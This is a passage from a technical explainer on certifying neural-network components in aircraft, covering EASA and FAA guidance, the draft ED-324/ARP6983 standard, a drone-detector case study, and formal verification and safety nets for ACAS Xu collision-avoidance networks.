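The error budget of Valot and colleagues suits a network that estimates a distance. For a network that gives yes-or-no answers, a similar rule is easy to derive. The embedded version can be wrong only where the original was wrong or where the two disagree, so

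$$\Pr(\text{embedded wrong}) \le \Pr(\text{original wrong}) + \Pr(\text{the two disagree})$$

The last term is easy to measure because it doesn't require labelled images. Developers can run both versions on any footage from the ODD and count disagreements. If they find none in 3,000 independent images, they can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on at most 0.1% of images, and therefore that the embedded version's error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the original's.

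The result applies to one computer and one set of software tools, and earlier approval does not automatically carry over if either changes. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant has to analyse the impact of any such change and work out which objectives to assess again.

### How the authorities check the work

Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the approval at the same time. Daedalean says that in April 2022 the project received an issue paper from the FAA and the European equivalent, a certification review item (CRI), from EASA.

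EASA also adopted a special condition that month, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). The document explains that EASA had received a proposal in a recent certification project to embed a neural network in a system, but it does not name an applicant. The condition is a single sentence, under which the applicant must demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the main chapter of EASA's first concept paper on machine learning and plan the system's development accordingly.

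This arrangement gives legal force to guidance that was not meant to be final. EASA still describes the next edition of the concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Not every objective applies to every system under the condition, because the concept paper scales the objectives to the system's criticality and type.

Oddly, EASA's stated reason for the special condition was that the rules for small aeroplanes were inadequate on explainability and ethics. It did not say the same of data or generalisation, which suggests that it thought the general rules on system safety already covered them. Explainability here means giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system reaches its results. For a traffic detector, this could be as simple as showing the pilot the camera image with the intruder marked. The ethics assessment includes questions about fairness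 and privacy, most of which will not apply to a glider detector.

The authorities then check the records in the four stage-of-involvement audits that they customarily use for airborne software. Applied to a learned component, they would divide up roughly as follows:

- The planning audit covers the ODD, the plan for collecting data, the metrics and the pass marks, before the developer has results to defend.
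- The development audit samples the data records and training logs, and traces a model version back to its data.
- The verification audit examines test results, generalisation bounds, robustness tests and the comparison with the embedded version.
- The final audit checks the finished configuration and the remaining open problems against the plans.

AIN (2025) reported in June that delegations from both authorities had made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices and completed two of the four audits. According to AOPA, the third was to begin that summer. If the audits followed the usual order, PilotEye had passed the audits of its plans and development records, but the authorities had not yet audited most of the behavioural evidence.

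### PilotEye and the runway-overrun system in December 2026

The expected date had already slipped by then. A brochure by Daedalean (2022) gave 2023 as the launch date, while AIN and Gouverneur both gave the end of 2025 as the expected certification date. No approval of PilotEye appears to have been announced by December 2026.

In January 2026, the European defence manufacturer Destinus announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). Destinus promised to continue the civil work, but most of the announcement concerns interceptors, cruise missiles and swarms of drones, and Gouverneur moved to a post overseeing military programmes. The announcement also calls Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming a certificate. Nothing public explains the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reflects an unresolved problem with the evidence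 or a change of priorities.

Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA had expected that the first applications might be runway overrun awareness and alerting systems, followed by traffic detection. An overrun system compares the remaining runway with the distance the aircraft needs to stop, and warns the crew if the margin is disappearing.

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer now has such a system approved for its E2 family of airliners. In December 2025, ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, announced that it had issued a special condition because the system uses frozen neural networks. *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family* (de Vries, 2026) reports that Embraer said on 17 July 2026 that EASA had also certified the system.

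This is probably EASA's first approval of an airborne system that contains a neural network, but that conclusion depends on EASA having approved the same design that ANAC described. De Vries does not mention neural networks, nor does Donald (2026) in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, and Dubois does not name a manufacturer.

Even if it did, the approval is a limited precedent for PilotEye. ANAC explains that Embraer chose multi-layer perceptrons, the same basic kind of network as the three-neuron example, because they calculate quickly and accurately with little memory. The system works from quantities such as speed, weight and configuration, and engineers can calculate a stopping distance by conventional means. In this it resembles the FAA's altitude adviser. Five years after the second CoDANN project ended, the approvals and agreements that authorities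 have made public are for networks that calculate from quantities like these, and none is for a network that interprets camera images.

### From guidance to law

EASA's guidance began as a series of concept papers. The first edition, in December 2021, covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person. Issue 2, in March 2024, added Level 2, in which the system takes some decisions or actions under human oversight. PilotEye and Embraer's overrun system only give warnings, so both belong in Level 1. The levels describe how person and machine divide the work, and are separate from development assurance levels.

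On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3. It adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved at all (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still lists the document as a proposal.

Binding rules are being developed separately, and their timing is largely due to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on subjects including data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the authorities must take them into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

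EASA's response is a two-step rulemaking task, RMT.0742. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and it applies to systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will fit this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026.

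According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal, and neither appears to have been published by early December. EASA expects industry standards, chiefly the draft ED-324/ARP6983, to provide much of the detail on means of compliance.

Until the rules are final, EASA approves learned components through special conditions and CRIs, one project at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast Europe's "top-down" approach with the FAA's "bottom-up" one, and the published guidance does differ. EASA gives applicants a list of objectives, whereas FAA applicants start with a white paper. Applicants to either agency still have to negotiate what counts as enough evidence.

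The guidance also limited how critical a learned component could be. EASA would initially accept only components that contained no items at IDAL A or B and were trained offline by supervised learning. Applicants could not avoid the limit by arguing that the network was a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to revisit these restrictions as assurance techniques improved.

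Proposed Issue 3 would widen the range of techniques to include reinforcement learning. EASA's announcement of the new issue does not mention lifting the limit on levels, and EASA does not appear to have withdrawn the limit anywhere else by December 2026, so an applicant should assume that it still applies. PilotEye, at level C, is just within the limit. Daedalean's 2022 brochure also described a future fully autonomous flight control system at up to level A, which EASA could not accept under that limit.

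## The certification plan under the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

A company that wants approval from both EASA and the FAA may have to do much of the work on a learned component twice. This problem hardly arises for conventional software, because both authorities accept DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE (working group WG-114) and SAE International (committee G-34) has been writing a counterpart for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

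The standard was still a draft in early December 2026, and its final text may differ from existing descriptions. The fullest public outline is EUROCAE and SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on Draft 7. Engineers who have worked with the drafts have also published papers about them.

### A layer between the system and its software

The existing standards for systems (ARP4754B) and for software and hardware items (DO-178C and DO-254) would not change. The draft adds a layer between the system and item standards for the ML component, called an ML constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this layer to DO-297, which does the same for aircraft computers that several functions share.

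The slides distinguish two kinds of constituent. In the first, the model is part of a single software or hardware item, such as a larger program in which a small network replaces a formula. The second contains several items, such as a program that resizes camera images and a separate processor that runs the network. The second kind needs more planning, because the combined items can perform worse than the trained model did even if each item passes its own tests.

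Within the layer, developers write the component's requirements and define its architecture. They collect and prepare the data, then build and train the model. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification checks that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet those requirements. The developers then hand the model to software and hardware engineers, who begin the second half of the W-shaped process.

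### A drone detector developed to the draft

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) followed an interim version of the draft to build a ground-based system that detects drones over sensitive sites. A radar locates objects, and a camera helps confirm what they are. The ML component takes a camera image and returns a box around each object, labelled with the object's type.

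The developers started from scenarios written by domain experts. In one, a 50-centimetre drone approaches from the left at 1 metre per second on a clear winter afternoon. They derived the system's ODD from these scenarios. It covers two types of drone, sizes from 0.5 to 1 metre, hours from 6 am to 10 pm, and lighting from sunny to slightly cloudy. They then wrote a second ODD for the ML component, which sets limits on the drone's size in pixels, its position in the frame and the image's average brightness. Software can measure these quantities in every image, so the developers could check the dataset directly against the second ODD.

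The check showed that about 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image, while the ODD called for an even spread. A network trained on those images might miss a drone entering from the side. To correct this, the developers surrounded each image with background images and cropped random windows that still contained the drone. This and other changes more than tripled the size of the dataset.

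The new images show the same drones on the same flights, so they add little independent evidence. Treating all 30,000 images as independent, when they come from 10,000 originals, makes the bound on the generalisation gap about 1.7 times too small.

They can also contaminate the test set. If each original exists in three versions and the developers put a random 80% of all the images into the training set, 96% of the test images would have at least one other version of the same original in the training set. Belcaid and colleagues split their data last, after creating the new images, so anyone who follows that order needs a rule that keeps all versions of an original in the same set.

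The requirements show why the draft has a separate validation step. The model must classify objects with at least 90% accuracy in two zones and 80% in the third, with a false alarm rate below 20%. Another line, as printed, requires the rate of drones *not* missed to be below 20%, so a detector that found one drone in ten would satisfy it. Belcaid and colleagues evidently meant the opposite. Less obviously, the ODD covers 6 am to 10 pm, which includes several hours of darkness in a European winter, but its lighting range leaves darkness out. Testing the model against the written requirements would not reveal either mistake.

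### Handing the model over

Under the draft, the software engineers work from an ML Model Description, which specifies every calculation in the frozen model and omits training details such as the loss function. If the embedded program reproduces this description faithfully, the developers don't have to repeat the first round of verification on the target computer.

The objectives leave room for interpretation, and Valot and colleagues propose four levels of detail for the description:

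- Level 0 gives only the mathematics, as if computers had unlimited precision.
- Level 1 adds the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it.
- Level 2 adds the order of the operations and the approximations for functions such as the exponential.
- Level 3 adds how the calculation uses the hardware, so that the embedded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

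The order of operations can change the result. The drone developers considered 16-bit floating-point numbers, a format that can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because each addition rounds back down, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A level 1 description would allow both answers.

A more detailed description leaves less room for the two versions to differ, but following it takes more work. An applicant whose model passed its tests comfortably can use a less detailed one, because the differences can fit within the error budget.

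### What the plan would contain

The system's certification plan would name the standard as the means of compliance for the ML component, alongside ARP4754B and DO-178C. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC) covers only software, so the applicant would also need to plan the work in the new layer. Because the draft's objectives depend on the severity of a failure's effects, the applicant has to establish the component's level in the plan before listing the objectives that apply.

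The table shows what such a plan might look like for the drone detector if its developers sought approval at level C. The activities after planning follow the outline by Bezzecchi and colleagues. Asterisks mark details from Belcaid and colleagues or Valot and colleagues, and everything else is illustrative, including the other document titles.

| Planned activity | Evidence | Document | Question from the authority |
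|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Component's level, applicable objectives, metrics and pass marks | ML component plan | Did the developers set the pass marks before they had results? |
| Requirements and architecture | Accuracy of 90% in two zones and 80% in the third*; ODD in terms of images* | Requirements specification | How do these percentages follow from the safety assessment? |
| Data management | Positions of objects before and after correction*; origin of every image | Dataset report | Do images from one flight appear in both the training and test sets? |
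| Model design | Training logs and a comparison of candidate networks | Design record | Which data and settings produced this version? |
| Validation | Review of the requirements against the experts' scenarios | Validation report | Does the system have to work on winter evenings? |
| Verification | Misses and false alarms in each zone, on flights not used in training | Verification report | Do the misses cluster on one type of drone or background? |
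| Handover | Operations, number formats and order of calculation* | ML Model Description* | Could another team build the same model from this document? |
| Implementation and integration | Comparison of the trained and embedded models; response within 50 milliseconds in the third zone* | Software Accomplishment Summary and integration report | Did the tests include the image resizing as well as the network? |

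A plan agreed in advance must also allow for changes to the ODD during development. Belcaid and colleagues say that the ODD is defined iteratively, and that designing the model may lead developers to refine it. Refining the ODD is reasonable, but it also lets developers turn a failure into a pass by excluding the conditions in which the model failed.

In a mild example, the drone detector's developers treat distant aeroplanes as outliers because they are hard to tell from drones, and suggest banning installation near airports to keep such aeroplanes rare. The restriction may be acceptable, but the customer has to know about it. A good plan would send every change to the ODD back through the safety assessment and require the developers to report what the model did in the excluded conditions.

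### Why the first issue stops at level C

The first issue covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in items at IDAL C or D, or at the equivalent grades for ground-based air traffic equipment. It leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the committee works by consensus, with the authorities taking part, and has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The committee's slides present the limit to level C as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Applicants still have to do the functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C.

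There are good technical reasons for a limit around level C. A large simulation campaign might supply the failure-free hours needed for a level C objective, but level B requires a hundred times as many. DO-178C also requires branch coverage at level B, which reveals very little about a network.

The limit applies to items, so it may allow some use of learned components in more critical functions if an independent conventional item can perform the same function.

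### Process evidence and product evidence

The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA's six characteristics of a trained model reflect this concern. It is understandable, since a drone detector could have flawless training records and still miss every white drone in front of a cloud.

Committee members argued for the draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, at Pham's invitation. They described it as a set of objectives that control development with rigour proportionate to the safety effect. System-level requirements guide performance, data quality and process, so the draft does cover the finished model's performance. They also argued that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the standard fills a gap without disrupting the existing standards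 around it.

The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in ML with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These claims are consistent only if "correct" means meeting a requirement that permits errors. A detector that misclassifies 15% of objects in the third zone would be correct in this sense, although nobody would call brake software correct if it made errors at that rate.

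The committee's best argument, which its slides don't spell out, is that much of the product evidence the FAA wants is only as good as the records behind it. A measured error rate means little if the test images were closely related to images in the training set, and nobody can tell that by examining the finished network. Data completeness, one of the FAA's own six characteristics, describes the data rather than the model.

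But good records cannot replace the measurements. Two training runs can follow the same plan and use the same data yet produce networks that miss different drones, and their records would look equally good. ML also lacks the track record that justifies relying on process evidence for conventional software. The FAA therefore seems right that approval should rest mainly on tests of the deployed model. The process records are needed to show that those tests can be trusted.

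An applicant can satisfy both authorities with one plan by writing requirements for the six characteristics and reporting the results under verification and integration. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to prepare to meet whichever authority's demand is stricter. They also warn that unless the authorities agree, the cost of duplicated certification would probably keep ML out of aircraft altogether.

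EASA needs the standard in time to support its rulemaking task, RMT.0742. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, keep its end-to-end technical scope, and reflect a wide range of industry practice drawn from multiple use cases.

Draft 7 covers both aircraft and air traffic management. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish its report on the use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 30 June 2027, six months after the target for the standard.

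### Publication status in December 2026

The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In 2024, Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from 1 August. By then the target was June 2026. In its April magazine, EUROCAE (2026) reported that the group had worked through all the formal objections and was aiming for the third quarter of 2026.

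That target date also passed. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the working group's page still listed ED-324 as a draft on 2 October, with a target of 31 December 2026. No notice of publication appears to have been issued by early December.

Even after the standard is published, EASA and the FAA would each have to recognise it as an accepted means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C. Until then, an applicant who wants to use it has to propose it case by case and should specify which draft the plan follows.

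## Checking a collision-avoidance network against its reference table

An applicant who follows the draft standard must still estimate most of a network's errors from samples. Engineers can get stronger evidence when the right answer to every input is known in advance, as it is for ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. These systems look up their advice in large precomputed tables, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace the tables and save memory. Engineers can compare such a network with its table entry by entry, or prove how it behaves over a range of inputs.

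### The table and the networks

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft. ACAS Xa, for crewed aircraft, tells the pilot to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns. To build the tables, the designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They then computed a score for every action in every state, and the system picks the action with the best score.

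Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table that ACAS Xu uses for turns. It has seven inputs:

- distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- bearing of the intruder
- heading of the intruder relative to one's own
- own speed
- intruder's speed
- time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- previous advisory

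The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and turns to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. After thinning, it has 120 million grid points with five scores each, which still need over 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers could hold something under 120 MB.

The first network had about 600,000 weights and took up only 2.4 MB. Its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million. It was also 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

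In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was almost the same with the final networks ($1.451 \times 10^{-4}$) as with the table ($1.472 \times 10^{-4}$). The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. But an average over encounters can hide a small set of states in which the networks give dangerous advice. Julian and colleagues accept that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they suggest using formal proof for that.

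### Proving a bound on three neurons

The three-neuron network that should warn of deviations beyond 10 metres from the runway centreline is small enough to check by hand. The faulty version was

$$h_1 = \max(0, x) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x) \qquad y = h_1 + 0.2\,h_2 - 10$$

with a warning when $y$ is positive. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose engineers want to prove that the network never gives a false warning, so $y \le 0$ for every $x$ from −10 to 10.

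A quick way is to work out the range of each neuron in turn. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 10, so $y$ is at most $10 + 2 - 10 = 2$. This doesn't prove the property, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 10 at once, which is impossible. A solver therefore splits the problem at the point where the ReLUs switch:

- If $x \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x - 10$, which is at most 0.
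- If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = -0.2x - 10$, which is at most −8.

The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds for every number in it, including all those that nobody tested.

The same method finds the fault. Engineers use the solver to search for an $x$ between −100 and −11 at which the network stays silent. Here $h_1$ is always 0, so the solver only needs an $x$ with $-0.2x - 10 \le 0$. It might return $x = -20$, which is in the silent zone that structural coverage missed.

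Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could need $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that avoids most of this splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The solver treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. As the bounds on the variables tighten, many ReLUs become fixed as always on or always off in the region, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some queries will probably always take a very long time.

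### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| For a similar intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
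| With an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| With a slower intruder close ahead and flying away, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| In a given region, the network outputs one particular advisory (four separate properties) | 1 each | All four proved |
| With large vertical separation, the network never orders a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
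| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network outputs "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and its reference table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour in the second row's 35 counterexamples was later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That may be right, but an authority should be wary when a developer drops a requirement after 35 of 36 networks have failed it. A certification plan would have to finalise the properties before anyone runs the solver.

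The proofs also cover less than a reader might assume from the table. The property about an approaching intruder applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft flying at more than 960 feet per second. This is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range by volume. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since close head-on encounters matter a great deal, but the solver timed out on the only property that covered the full range of all five inputs. The approaching-intruder property also rules out only "clear of conflict", so a network that turned the aircraft towards the intruder would satisfy it.

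A single correct advisory does not ensure that the aircraft miss each other, because the system issues a new one every second while both aircraft keep moving. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks' advisories together with the aircraft's motion. They started from all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, then worked backwards, one second at a time, to find the earlier states from which the networks' advisories would lead to them. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks.

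The analysis found collisions even under assumptions that favoured the networks, namely perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Some occurred in the original system without rounding. The networks were early prototypes, so these collisions are not evidence against ACAS Xu itself, but they show that a list of proved properties may provide little information about the hazard.

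### Larger networks and rounding errors

Solvers have improved a lot since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools, most of which ran on graphics processors. One benchmark network has 138 million parameters, but its properties concern small changes to particular pictures, so each proof covers only a tiny region of the network's possible inputs. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

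Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. In the three-neuron example, $y$ is exactly 0 at $x = 10$, so any upward rounding error would produce a false warning that the proof had ruled out.

The solver, Reluplex, also rounded numbers, because it used floating-point arithmetic instead of exact arithmetic, which was too slow. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the result but don't guarantee that it's correct.

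The competition's organisers faced the same issue. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and required the counterexample's inputs to meet the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another implementation.

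An applicant can account for rounding errors by proving a property with a margin. If the aircraft's version of the three-neuron network can differ from exact arithmetic by at most 0.001, engineers can prove $y \le -0.1$ for deviations up to 9.9 metres, and rounding then cannot cause a false warning in that range. The margin must come from a bound on the difference between the two versions, like the error budget of Valot and colleagues.

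### Safety nets

A safety net is a simpler way to achieve full agreement with the reference table, which even hundreds of proved properties would not establish. Engineers run the network on every grid point, find the points where its advisory differs from the table's, and store the correct advisories for those points in a smaller table. In flight, a conventional check module first looks for the current input in the smaller table. If the input is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

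Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced this hybrid design for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes between neighbouring table values and used solvers to check that, throughout each box, the network could output only advisories consistent with the table. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. The network agreed with the table in about 95% of cases. The work covered only encounters with no vertical separation and one speed for each aircraft. In 2022, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues turned the design into an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation. They argued that the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement with it amounts to exhaustive verification against requirements.

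Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems. HCAS orders turns, and VCAS orders climbs and descents. (A mebibyte, MiB, is about 1.05 megabytes.)

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | Distance, bearing, relative heading | Relative altitude, both vertical speeds, time to closest approach |
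| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The developers trained and tested each network on the same data. This would normally invalidate the test, but it is legitimate here because the system first rounds every input to the nearest grid point. The network receives only inputs that the developers have checked, so they want it to memorise the data.

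The networks failed on roughly 7,500 grid points in HCAS and 800,000 in VCAS. Christensen and colleagues attribute many of the HCAS errors to angles, since −180° and 180° are the same direction but are far apart as input values. The typical VCAS network did much better than the HCAS networks, but the VCAS average was worse, which suggests that a few of the nine VCAS networks did badly. The safety net corrects all of these errors before they reach the aircraft, but each one takes up memory.

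The memory savings are less convincing than the agreement. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a 4 GiB table for the real ACAS X and report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS have far fewer grid points than the real system. A plain array storing only the best advisory, at one byte per grid point, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB that the networks and safety nets take together. A more compact file format could reduce the complete VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, smaller than its plain array.

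Recording only the best advisory also omits the scores, which the real system needs. When sensor readings are uncertain, ACAS Xu combines the scores for several possible states. The final networks in the 2026 study learn only which advisory is best, so they could not support this step. A safety net for the full system would have to store scores as well, and its developers would have to decide how far a network's score may differ from the table's.

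Scaling up will be hard. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (118 knots), while the standards for ACAS Xu cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full ranges at similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

### What the evidence could satisfy

Christensen and colleagues map safety nets to the learning assurance objectives in EASA's second concept paper. The table combines part of their mapping with a similar one for solver proofs. The solver-proof mapping is a judgement about where such proofs would fit.

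| Evidence | EASA objective | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Solver proof of a stated property | LM-10: verify the trained model against its requirements (for that property only) | Behaviour outside the region, and requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Solver proof that small input changes don't alter the advisory | LM-12: stability of the trained model | Inputs far from the chosen points |
| Comparison with the table at every grid point | LM-04 and LM-14: set and verify generalisation bounds; LM-10 | States between grid points, and errors in the table |
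| The same comparison on the aircraft's computer | IMP-11: verify the deployed model against its requirements | Later changes to the hardware or software tools |
| Check that inputs are within the permitted ranges | LM-13: robustness in adverse conditions (in part) | What the wider system does with an input outside them |

For objective LM-04, a safety net makes the gap exactly zero on the grid, whereas the bounds that developers compute from training data are usually useless for large networks. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper would split this objective into a bound estimated beforehand and one verified afterwards, and the safety net provides only the verified bound.

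The zero gap does not measure how well the grid represents the real encounter. Bearings in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 5,000 feet that is about 390 feet sideways, which is a large error when 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Julian and colleagues report that the original table also used the nearest grid point, so it has the same weakness. They credit their network's better results in some encounters to its smoother output between grid points, an advantage that the 2026 design lacks. The boxes of the 2021 design did cover the states between grid points, but they required much more computation and covered only a narrow range of encounters.

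Rounding is easier to deal with here than in a solver proof. If the aircraft's computer rounds differently from the workstation, the network could give a wrong advisory at a grid point that is missing from the safety net. Developers can rule this out by repeating the comparison on the aircraft's computer. The workstation's processor took about 46 microseconds per VCAS input, or about half an hour for the whole grid, so a computer 100 times slower would finish in about two days.

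Comparing the network with the table cannot show whether the table itself is right. Julian and colleagues found that an earlier table often declared an aircraft clear of conflict too soon and then had to issue another alert, so the scores were revised. In one of their simulated encounters, the network turned the aircraft in the opposite direction from the table's advisory and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table would have allowed. A safety net treats such a disagreement as an error and restores the table's advisory.

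Flaws in the reference table matter less for certification than they seem to. If the authority has accepted the table as the specification, a conventional system would have the same flaws, and the applicant only has to show that the network adds no new ones. The applicant also has to connect the table's grid to real operations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists an EASA objective, DA-03, that requires developers to trace the parameters of the component's operational design domain (ODD) to the conditions in which the whole system operates. A fixed speed of 118 knots would be hard to justify under that objective. EASA could still rule the network out, because it initially excludes items at assurance levels A and B, and a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

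### Why camera images are different

The comparison works because the reference table, computed before any network was trained, gives the right advisory for every grid point. No such table exists for a network that detects gliders or airport signs, so the applicant has to rely on labelled samples.

Solvers can process image networks, but they need a precise property to prove, and "there is a glider in this image" can't be written as a set of limits on pixel values. Solvers usually check instead whether a network's answer stays the same when a given image changes slightly. One of the competition's benchmarks allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255 of its range. The two networks in that benchmark classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a stable answer may still be wrong.

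For networks that process measurements rather than images, engineers can specify some of the correct behaviour but not all of it. In a benchmark contributed by Collins Aerospace, networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. No complete table of right answers exists, but engineers know some rules, such as which way the estimate should move when a reading gets worse, and can use a solver to check whether the networks follow them.

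One workaround for networks that take camera images is to put a second network in front of the one under test. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The solver then has to search only these four inputs for a position and heading at which the steering command is outside its limits. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and as with any simulator, the applicant has to show that these are close enough to real ones.

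## Overarching Properties applied to a runway alignment system

An applicant with a level A network that steers an aircraft by camera has no reference table to compare it with and no industry standard that covers it, so the applicant would have to propose a means of compliance from scratch. The FAA and NASA have spent a decade working on a structure for such proposals, the Overarching Properties. Under this approach, an authority could approve any product that has the three properties of intent, correctness and innocuity.

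*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the Overarching Properties to a demanding example, a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA published the study, by researchers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, in July 2026.

### The three properties

The properties came out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015, and the working group tried to reduce the objectives of existing standards to a very short list. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the definitions. In slightly simplified form, they are:

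- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including the needs that come from regulations and the safety assessment.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that record requires under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal ones.
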